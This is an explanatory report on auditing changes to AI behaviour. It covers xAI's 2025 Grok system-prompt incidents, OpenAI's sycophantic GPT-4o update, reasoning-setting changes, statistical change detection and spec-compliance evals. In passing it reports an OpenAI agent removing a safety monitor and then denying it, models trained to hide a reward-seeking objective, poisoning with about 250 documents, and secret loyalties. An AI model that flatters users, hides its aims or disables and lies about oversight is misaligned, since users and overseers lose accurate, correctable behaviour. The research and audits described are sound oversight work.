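To investigate a suspected unauthorised edit, an auditor would still need the full internal history, including names and approvals, under a duty of confidentiality. The developer would have to keep that history long enough for someone to ask for it. If OpenAI discarded its working drafts after each release, an auditor who suspected a sentence in the August 2026 version could only compare that version with the December one.

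## The 2025 changes to Grok's instructions

Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had to explain why its chatbot Grok had started to misbehave, and each time it blamed a change to Grok's instructions. Grok has its own website and app, and it also replies publicly on X, the social network xAI owns, when a user types "@grok" in a post.

xAI's explanations differed, and people have since mixed them up. Only the change in May was clearly an unauthorised edit.

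### February: users read the prompt

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February. About a week later, several X users found a new line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had no public repository of prompts at the time, but it didn't stop Grok from repeating its prompt to users who asked.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. Babuschkin didn't name the employee but said they had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Nolan describes the episode as brief but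 doesn't say when the employee made the edit or when xAI removed it.

The edit may not have been unauthorised in the strict sense. Babuschkin said the employee hadn't asked anyone, but he didn't say that a rule required employees to ask. If xAI let any engineer change the prompt alone, the problem was that policy. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because outsiders had seen the line and complained, but by then the line was already affecting answers.

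Removing the instruction didn't bring back all of Grok's old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok had previously named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. In tests that April it no longer did, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. Grok also searches X, so it may have found different posts. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

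### May: someone got around the review process

In the early hours of Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the @grok bot on X. For several hours the bot replied to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts, journalists and human rights groups dispute. One user had asked about a picture of a dog. Others had asked about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

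Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting a statement late on Thursday.

VentureBeat published the statement in full. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. It promised three remedies:

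- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI didn't name anyone. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company blamed an employee, but the statement only implies this, through the promise about employees. With a time and no name, people guessed. Gizmodo (2025) worked out that it was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where Musk was about to land, while stressing that it had no proof he was involved.

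Even the time of the change is uncertain by an hour. xAI gave it as 3:15 a.m. Pacific Standard Time, but California is on daylight time in May. The change was made at 11:15 UTC if xAI meant standard time, or at 10:15 UTC if it meant local time. Anyone comparing the time of the change with that of the first strange reply would need to know which.

xAI's statement also left out the wording of the change. The only version available came from Grok itself, which gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered text. Platformer warned that chatbots make things up and that Grok in particular shouldn't be trusted on this. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, generally takes a more favourable view of extracted prompts. In a Hacker News discussion, *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*, he argued that different people using different tricks tend to recover the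 same text, and that models are very good at repeating what they have just read. In February, Babuschkin confirmed the line that users had extracted. Without a similar confirmation for May, Tufekci's version is plausible but unproven.

xAI then put its prompts on GitHub. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found that they contained mostly technical instructions and no sign of political influence. This was to be expected, because xAI had already restored the earlier prompt. If xAI had published the history from 13 May onwards, including the bad version and the revert, anyone could have read the diff.

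The missing text also makes a second incident harder to explain. On 15 May Grok questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which had reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. But *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* noted that one of the prompts xAI published that week called Grok "extremely skeptical", so an approved instruction may have contributed. A group of US lawmakers later wrote that xAI had blamed the unauthorised modification for the Holocaust comment. The Decoder reported that, as of 19 May, xAI hadn't said whether the modification and the comment were connected.

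### July: published instructions and revived ones

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the same holiday weekend xAI updated its public instructions to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated. xAI also added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.

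On 8 July the @grok bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). The posts were public, so users noticed immediately. xAI stopped the bot's replies on X that day.

The newly published instructions seemed the likely cause. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, pointed to them in an interview with Fortune (2025), and Willison made the same guess on 10 July.

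Late on 11 July xAI gave a different explanation, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally added a set of old instructions to what the model received. The update was active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July.

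A chatbot's instructions don't have to come from one file. A program can assemble them from several places each time someone asks a question. If xAI's explanation is right, the model received something like this on 8 July:

```
main instructions      from the prompt that xAI published
old instructions       added by the updated code, not published
posts from the thread  different for each reply
```

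An engineer could add or remove the middle part without touching the published file, whose history would remain accurate and show nothing.

xAI said it had run ablations, tests in which engineers remove or alter parts of a system to see which ones cause a problem. It blamed three of the old instructions. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, according to xAI, they led Grok to echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

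In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave lawmakers the same account in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. She called the cause "a bug, plain and simple" and said the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

### Was the July change unauthorised?

Chan attributes the July posts to an unauthorised change to the system prompt, but xAI and Lim called the change unintended. An unintended change can still be authorised if a reviewer approves a code update without noticing that it will switch on an old paragraph. xAI didn't say who had reviewed this update, so Chan could be right, but his description fits the May incident much better. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, counts only the February and May incidents as unauthorised prompt changes.

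xAI added the "politically incorrect" instruction openly, and it appears in the published commits. Lawler, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, notes that this instruction is separate from the ones xAI blamed. Willison checked the repository and found that the line about offending people never appeared in its history.

The commits don't support the claim of an unauthorised edit. They are consistent with xAI's explanation that the harmful text came from elsewhere, but they can't confirm it, because the public history would look the same if an employee had secretly inserted the old lines.

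The full list of old instructions that xAI released called Grok "extremely skeptical", as did the prompts published in May. This overlap makes it more believable that the old instructions were once in normal use. If they were, the line about offending people either dates from before xAI began publishing its prompts or comes from a prompt that xAI never published.

xAI's account also leaves open how much the approved instructions contributed. They were in the public prompt on 8 July, and the company hasn't published the results of its ablations. In tests by *The New York Times*, which The Decoder summarised, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, after xAI's deliberate updates. Moving an answer about taxes is very different from producing praise for Hitler, but the tests do show that small approved edits had large effects.

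Willison added to his post a further objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that the system prompt can't be the whole explanation because adjusting it doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if the model hadn't changed, as Lim said, it may have been too easy to push all along.

After the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3's prompt. The prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, contained a similar permission, according to The Decoder. Perhaps xAI first suspected that the line had caused the posts and then decided it hadn't, or perhaps different people maintained the two prompts. A diff can't show which explanation is right, but a sentence in the commit message could.

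Reports disagree about when xAI added the line. Hansen said Monday 7 July, while Lawler's article and the *Times* tests point to Sunday 6 July. A commit made on Sunday evening in California would carry Monday's date in UTC, which may fully explain the difference. xAI may also have published the text and put it into use on different days.

### The seven questions put to the three episodes

The table gives the answers available to someone outside xAI.

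| Question | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What text changed, and when? | One known line; no exact time | Approximate time; no confirmed wording | Wording and time, both from xAI |
| Which person made the change? | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who approved it, and under what rule? | Nobody; rule unclear | Nobody, although xAI had a review process | Unknown |
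| Is the record complete and unaltered? | No public record existed | Published record starts after the change | Published record lacks the lines xAI blamed |
| Did the text govern the running model? | Yes, as xAI confirmed | Yes, according to xAI | Yes, according to xAI |
| What did it do to behaviour? | Grok ignored certain sources | Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated replies | Grok echoed and produced hate speech; exact causes disputed |
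| What did the rollback restore? | The prompt, but not all the earlier answers | The earlier prompt | xAI deleted the old lines and rewrote the code around them |

xAI must have known more than this. In February, Babuschkin knew which employee had made the edit and where that person had worked before. He may have learned it from the prompt's history, or the employee may have owned up.

In May, xAI knew that someone had bypassed review at 3:15, so it almost certainly had a record of the edit's time and some way to see that an approval was missing. The record probably also named an account, but that may not have been enough to identify a person. PHP's investigators ran into this problem when someone else used the accounts of two well-known developers. xAI could still have told the public whether it had identified anyone, without giving a name.

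In July, xAI could list the old instructions and date the update, presumably from its code history or a log of what it had deployed. A stored copy of the complete instructions sent with each reply would have been more useful. An engineer could have compared the instructions for a reply from Monday afternoon with those for one from Tuesday morning and immediately seen the added lines. xAI would still have needed the ablations to find out which lines caused the damage.

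The public could verify much less. In February, users read the line themselves. In May and July, they had screenshots of Grok's posts, and CNBC also reproduced the May responses. xAI is the only source for the times, the missing approval and the coding mistake. Many of the May replies disappeared from X, so outsiders had to rely on copies people happened to save.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

In their letter of 21 July, the lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks on prompt changes it had introduced, and set a deadline of 11 August. Chan notes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 doesn't describe any measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt. In her reply to a different group of lawmakers, Lim listed more testing before release. Such tests might catch a prompt that makes Grok praise Hitler, but they don't stop an employee from bypassing the process.

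The July incident was an early test of the monitoring. xAI said it observed bad responses on the morning of 8 July, but the update remained active until the afternoon. That evening Grok's account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping xAI identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). A monitoring team may well have been working too, but if so, it took hours to stop Grok from publicly praising Hitler.

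xAI did keep the promise to publish prompts, at least for a while. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, the repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to the requests of outside developers.

The repository was most useful a week after the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI had found that when people asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions to align itself with the company. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about MechaHitler. Willison (2025) could link to the commits that addressed both problems. In one, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI had explained why it made the changes, and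 anyone could read the new wording in the repository.

Willison quotes these commits without naming who made them. A commit's author name would not reliably show who wrote the change, because Git accepts any name a person types. Willison also describes the repository as updated by hand, so the person named may only have copied the text from xAI's internal systems.

Manual updates make the GitHub repository unreliable for detecting tampering. An employee who bypasses review to change Grok's prompt has no reason to copy the change to GitHub. If the repository had existed on 14 May, it would probably have shown the old, harmless prompt while the bot was talking about South Africa. Willison urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. Automatic updates would have exposed the May edit if they had read the prompt from the same place as the bot. They could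 still have missed the July instructions, which came from other code. Proving that a published prompt is the one running requires stronger technical measures.

Jeremy Howard, an AI educator, also said in the Hacker News discussion that the repository didn't match the prompts in use. He compared it to X's earlier publication of its recommendation algorithm, which in his view was a snapshot of part of the code.

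Asking Grok for its prompt, as users did in February, gets closer to the text in use but isn't dependable either. In July 2025, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, wouldn't reveal its prompt. He later added that the apparent refusal might be a display fault, and that the text it did show might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

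xAI's updates then became rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of the repository's last update. A copy of the page from September 2026, by which time xAI was calling itself SpaceXAI there, gives 18 November 2025. Three of the company's other repositories had updates from 10 September 2026, so it had gone almost ten months without touching the prompts while it continued to publish other code. The public had 66 issues and 27 proposed changes open on the prompt repository. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, still described the repository as "actively updated" in May 2026, although a status panel on the same page put the last commit six months earlier.

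xAI had since moved on to newer models. In August 2026, Tech Dev Notes, a site that follows changes to AI products, found settings for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 in the company's code. Unless those models still use the prompts from November 2025, the repository no longer shows Grok's current instructions. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products.

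When the latest published change is old, an outsider can't tell whether xAI stopped changing the prompts or only stopped publishing the changes. xAI could remove this doubt by posting a dated notice each month, even when nothing has changed.

xAI already uses a better method for Grok Build, its coding agent. In July 2026 the agent's public code included a file that records which commit in xAI's internal repository the code came from, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src* (2026). If xAI did the same for its prompts, outsiders still couldn't look up the internal commit, but an auditor with access to the company's systems could find it and see who made the change and who approved it.

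## When behaviour changes and the specification does not

xAI could trace Grok's misbehaviour to sentences in its instructions. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, there was no such sentence to find. OpenAI had changed the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and its Model Spec already discouraged flattery.

### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later. OpenAI began releasing the new version on 24 April and finished the next day. The model praised people too readily and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

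OpenAI makes such an update by training an existing model further. It first shows the model examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it fits the Model Spec and whether users like it.

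For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model handled memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the training system scores two possible answers:

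| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Score if thumbs count for 20% | Score if thumbs count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The candid answer scores higher overall at 20%, but the flattering one does at 30%. Training at 30% therefore pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody has written an instruction to flatter and the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

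### Why the checks missed it

The new version's results on OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more thumbs-ups. A model that had learned to flatter users would probably do well on that measure.

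The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. The test results were good, and OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when test results are good.

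So the update was a mistake, but OpenAI had approved it. An audit trail that stored approvals with their reasons, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend, could have recorded both the testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them.

The Model Spec's history would not have helped an auditor. A copy on Longterm Wiki shows that the first of OpenAI's two statements linked to a section on avoiding sycophancy in the version of 11 April 2025. The rule was in the text 13 days before the release began. An auditor who compared that version with an identical one from the end of the month could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had changed nothing important.

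A more useful history would have recorded the reward signals and their weights. That list is short enough to keep in a wiki or a Git repository, where the new thumbs signal would have appeared as an added line. Investigators would have known from the diff where to look first, though nobody could have predicted the flattery from it.

In its public release note of 25 April, OpenAI announced "subtle changes to the way it responds" and said they made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The company later admitted that it had said too little in its notes. It may not have known what else to say. When it announced another GPT-4o update in August 2024, it had explained that describing exactly how a model's answers had changed was still a research problem.

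### Restoring a model

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Restoring a model takes more work than restoring a wiki page. The developer needs a stored copy of the old weights and has to switch over every machine that runs the new ones. OpenAI could do this because it still had the earlier version and the fault was only a few days old.

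Restoring the old weights also discards the update's improvements. MediaWiki's rollback has a similar drawback, but there an editor can use undo instead. Training has no dependable equivalent of undo. The thumbs signal, the memory changes and the fresher data had all shaped the same weights, so OpenAI could not reliably remove the effect of just one. To keep the other changes, it would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs signal.

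Some effects would have outlasted the rollback. Users still had the model's advice, and some may have acted on it. They had also rated the flattering answers, and those ratings could encourage the same fault if OpenAI used them in a later training run. An auditor should also ask what happened to Sunday's prompt edit, which OpenAI wrote to restrain the flattering model. OpenAI's account doesn't mention removing the edit once the older model was back.

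OpenAI announced another rollback within six weeks, on 6 June 2025. It was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, that it had released less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. Automated monitoring had shown that its content filters were flagging more answers. This case is more reassuring, but automatic detection of this kind works only for faults that the filters can recognise. They would not flag a flattering answer about a business plan, because it breaks no content rule.

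### A reasoning setting lowered by mistake

A developer can also change a model's answers without altering its weights or prompt. ChatGPT lets users choose how long OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem before answering. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Light and Standard levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had seen that users preferred faster answers. It also unintentionally lowered the Extended level, which people choose for hard questions.

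OpenAI restored the Extended level on 4 February, 25 days later, and explained the mistake in a release note that day. It had published no separate note in January, even for the two reductions it had intended. A user who thought the model had become worse at difficult problems that month had no announcement to check.

A revision history would have suited this case well if it had covered the settings. With invented values, the January change might have looked like this:

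```
- light      10
+ light       8
- standard   30
+ standard   24
- extended   90
+ extended   72
```

A reviewer who had agreed to two changes would have seen three in the diff. But if the program had calculated the Extended value as three times the Standard one, the file would have contained only the first two settings. The diff would have matched the approval exactly, and Extended would still have fallen from 90 to 72. An engineer could have caught that only by comparing the values the program used before and after the change.

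The rollback was simple because restoring the old number also restored the old behaviour, but it could not improve the answers people had received in the meantime.

### Eight changes between two specifications

OpenAI released versions of its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Between those dates its release notes describe these changes to models already in use:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
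|---|---|
| 10 January | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, partly by mistake |
| 22 January | New system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality |
| 3 February | A further small cut to Standard thinking time |
| 4 February | Extended thinking time restored |
| 10 February | More measured tone in GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 3 March | Fewer caveats and dead ends in GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 16 March | Fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" in GPT-5.3 Instant |
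| 28 May | Easier reading and fewer bullet points in GPT-5.5 Instant |

That makes eight changes in six entries, since the 4 February note covers three changes. The March entry on caveats is headed as an update, but it may be the launch note for GPT-5.3 Instant, which has no other. Excluding it leaves seven changes in five entries.

Most of these are stylistic. The reduction in caveats could be more serious, because some caveats are necessary warnings, and the note describes the removed ones only as unnecessary. To judge whether OpenAI was right about that, someone would need to compare answers from before and after 3 March on subjects such as medicine.

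Model retirements also changed the behaviour users saw. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. A user could therefore notice a change in manner partway through a conversation even though nobody had altered either model.

The true number of changes is probably higher, because the notes are incomplete. They list an update to GPT-5.5 Instant but no launch of GPT-5.5. They also list no Model Spec release before September 2025, although OpenAI published versions in February and April of that year. The notes show no Spec release between December 2025 and August 2026, but an auditor should check the Spec's changelog and archive of dated versions before treating those eight months as a gap.

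### Four teams look for a hidden objective

OpenAI made its changes in good faith and eventually described them, but someone who trained a model to pursue a secret aim would do neither. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether investigators could find such an aim.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One of the supposed errors was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited errors that were described in the documents but left out of this second round of training, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a few odd habits. The researchers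 also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams then examined the model without knowing its hidden objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The training data was especially valuable because it contained the invented documents. A developer that deletes its training data after each run would destroy this kind of evidence.

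Four teams are too few to show how often an investigation like this would succeed, and only one of them worked without inside access. All four also knew they were supposed to look for something wrong. An auditor checking a normal release would have less reason to keep going after a day of ordinary answers. Still, the result is discouraging for outsiders, who usually have no more access than the team without inside access did.

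A secret loyalty to one person or group could be harder to find than a tendency to add chocolate to recipes. The model might behave normally until a situation arose in which the loyalty mattered, and most tests would never create one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that disloyal models could also pass on their loyalty if developers use them to build their successors.

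Someone might need only a little data to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents could make a model respond abnormally to a chosen trigger. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text. The planted behaviour was simple, mainly producing gibberish, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents could create a lasting loyalty. But it does suggest that investigators can't rely on poisoned documents making up a noticeable share of the training data.

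Chan proposes that developers describe in their safety frameworks how they will audit training data for secret loyalties. Training data is a better place to look for such loyalties than the published specification.

### Detecting a change from outside

Outsiders have a better chance if they only want to know whether a model has changed. They can send it the same questions at two different times and compare the answers. But a model's output is usually partly random, so the answers will differ even when the model hasn't changed. A statistical test estimates whether they differ more than chance would explain.

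Suppose a tester is interested in one behaviour, which appears in a share *p* of answers before a suspected change and a share *q* afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the tester needs approximately this many answers at each time:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

To detect a rise in a behaviour from 50% to 60% of answers, a tester needs about 380 answers from before the change and 380 from after. To detect that a model now helps switch off logging in 3% of attempts, up from 1%, the tester needs about 760 from each period. The second change is more alarming but takes twice as many questions to detect, and the tester must also have thought to ask about logging.

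More general tests compare whole answers without singling out a behaviour. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure of how similar two pieces of text are. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the first period, and *y* and *y′* are answers from the second, the test calculates:

average similarity(*x*, *x′*) + average similarity(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average similarity(*x*, *y*)

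The result is close to zero if answers from different periods are as similar to one another as answers from the same period. To judge whether a larger result could be due to chance, a tester can pool the answers, split them at random many times, and count how often the random splits give a result at least as large.

This test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services offering models from Meta, which publishes its weights, and found that 11 gave different answers from the published version. Nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of GPT-4o, so a tester can only compare its answers with ones collected before the change.

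Later methods are cheaper and more sensitive. Some services report log probabilities, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, requested a single fragment at a time and compared the average log probabilities. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A developer can prevent this test by withholding the probabilities.

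*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that weakness by using only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts where two fragments are almost equally likely to begin the answer, so that a tiny change in the model can change which is more likely. The method matched the best tests based on probabilities and cost about one-thirtieth as much as existing methods. However, the researchers showed that such prompts are easy to find only for models that don't reason before answering.

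Regular testing makes false alarms more common. A tester who checks a model every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the model never changes. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to roughly one every three years, but the tester then needs to ask more questions to detect real changes as reliably.

A test that correctly detects a change in behaviour shows very little about the cause. Between 24 and 29 April 2025, a good test of GPT-4o could have detected the new weights, the edit to the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and the return of the old weights. It could also have detected the change to the reasoning setting in January 2026. An unauthorised edit and an approved one with the same effect would produce the same answers, so an outsider cannot tell from the answers who made a change or whether anyone approved it, however many questions they ask. The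 test can show when behaviour changed, and an auditor inside the company can match that date against its deployment records.

The tester may also be using a different model from other people. During an A/B test, only some users receive the new version. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6's answers shorter and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, so a tester with a Plus account could have correctly reported no change while many other users noticed one.

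### When the text changes and the model stays the same

OpenAI also published its rewritten Model Spec on 29 October. The shared date of the two announcements is no evidence that the new text caused the less flattering answers. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new document and said it was testing new training methods to teach its values.

A model's behaviour can differ from its specification for reasons besides slow training. OpenAI explains that training can't cover every situation people will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The week before the rewrite, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. An auditor investigating such a case should not assume someone has tampered with the rules or the training.

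A new rule can therefore sit in the specification for months without affecting anyone. If someone improperly weakens a rule and a colleague restores it before the next training run, an auditor's behavioural tests will correctly find no effect, even though the edit was unauthorised. Readers might also believe that the model already follows a strict rule that the developer has only just added in response to public criticism.

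### Measuring how well a model follows its specification

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own attempt to measure the difference between model behaviour and the Spec. The evaluation uses 596 test prompts covering 225 specific points in the Spec, each with a short note explaining what counts as compliance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, then scores the answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7.

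| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-5 Thinking got the highest score on a test that it also marked, which may have given it an advantage, although the researchers compared the marking notes with human judgments and investigated disagreements. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often they come up.

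An edit to one rule could easily go unnoticed in the overall score. Each of the 225 points has fewer than three prompts on average. If a model went from always following one rule to never following it, its total would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points, and random variation could easily move the total by more than that. An auditor would have to look at the prompts for that rule, and would probably need to write many more.

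Kessler's weakened rule about logging might not have been tested. Guo and Wolfe's prompts cover text conversations and mostly imitate ordinary users with simple requests. OpenAI uses other, internal tests for agents, the models most likely to have a chance to switch off a log.

The scores also depend on which version of the Spec the grader reads. GPT-4o's 72% partly reflects rules that OpenAI wrote after training it, as Guo and Wolfe acknowledge. To separate the two effects, an auditor could score the old and new models against both the old and new texts. With invented results, that might give:

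| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 82% |
| New model | 89% | 83% |

If a developer reported only the old model's score on the old text and the new model's score on the new text, its model would appear to have become seven points worse. The full table shows that the two models score almost equally well when judged against the same text, and that most of the fall comes from the stricter wording.

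Outsiders have made similar measurements. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers, using language models to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice. At the time, Anthropic had published only its short constitution of 2023. Outside tests can measure whether a model follows the published rules, but the developer may have trained it on unpublished ones.

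### Chan's proposals for reporting adherence

Chan wants developers to publish this kind of evidence regularly. He wants the document that accompanies a new model to give test results for each behaviour in the specification, or explain why there are none. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, discusses avoiding destructive actions, but Chan found no clear test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should.

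He also proposes that developers keep measuring after release and collect serious violations in one place, with an account of what happened, how they investigated, and what they changed. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update already does much of this. Finally, developers should describe the process behind the results, including whether a particular employee is responsible for adherence and whether staff can report serious violations.

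If OpenAI had measured sycophancy and published the results weekly in 2025, anyone could have seen and dated the sudden rise at the end of April. Listing the specification version behind each model in these reports would also help auditors distinguish a model whose training has not caught up with the specification from one that has drifted away from its rules.

Chan acknowledges several limits. Developers could misreport their results or make honest mistakes, and outsiders would struggle to check. Developers might also not follow the processes they describe. The most informative details, such as how a company produces its training data, may be too commercially sensitive to publish. Even accurate scores can be hard to interpret. The difference between 95% and 98% may mean nothing, and a low score may reflect a difficult rule rather than a careless developer.

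Publishing scores could also make specifications worse. A developer under pressure to show good results might replace a demanding rule with a vague one, or delete it, so that the score rises while the model behaves as before. Readers who saw only the scores would think the model had improved, but comparing the two versions of the specification would show that the developer had changed the rule instead.

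## Public logs and hardware attestation: Certificate Transparency and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Comparing two versions of a specification is useful only if the developer hasn't quietly rewritten the older one. Anyone with a saved copy can check this, but few people will save every version of every developer's document. Certificate Transparency addresses a similar problem in web security by letting anyone check a very long record using one short saved hash.

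The records are website certificates, signed files that link a site's name to a public key. A browser uses the certificate for google.com to check that it has reached the real site. The browser accepts certificates from any of the organisations it trusts to issue them, called certificate authorities. Any of these can issue a certificate for any site, so an intruder needs to break into only one.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

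In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July produced the first false one. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of the official investigation, identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

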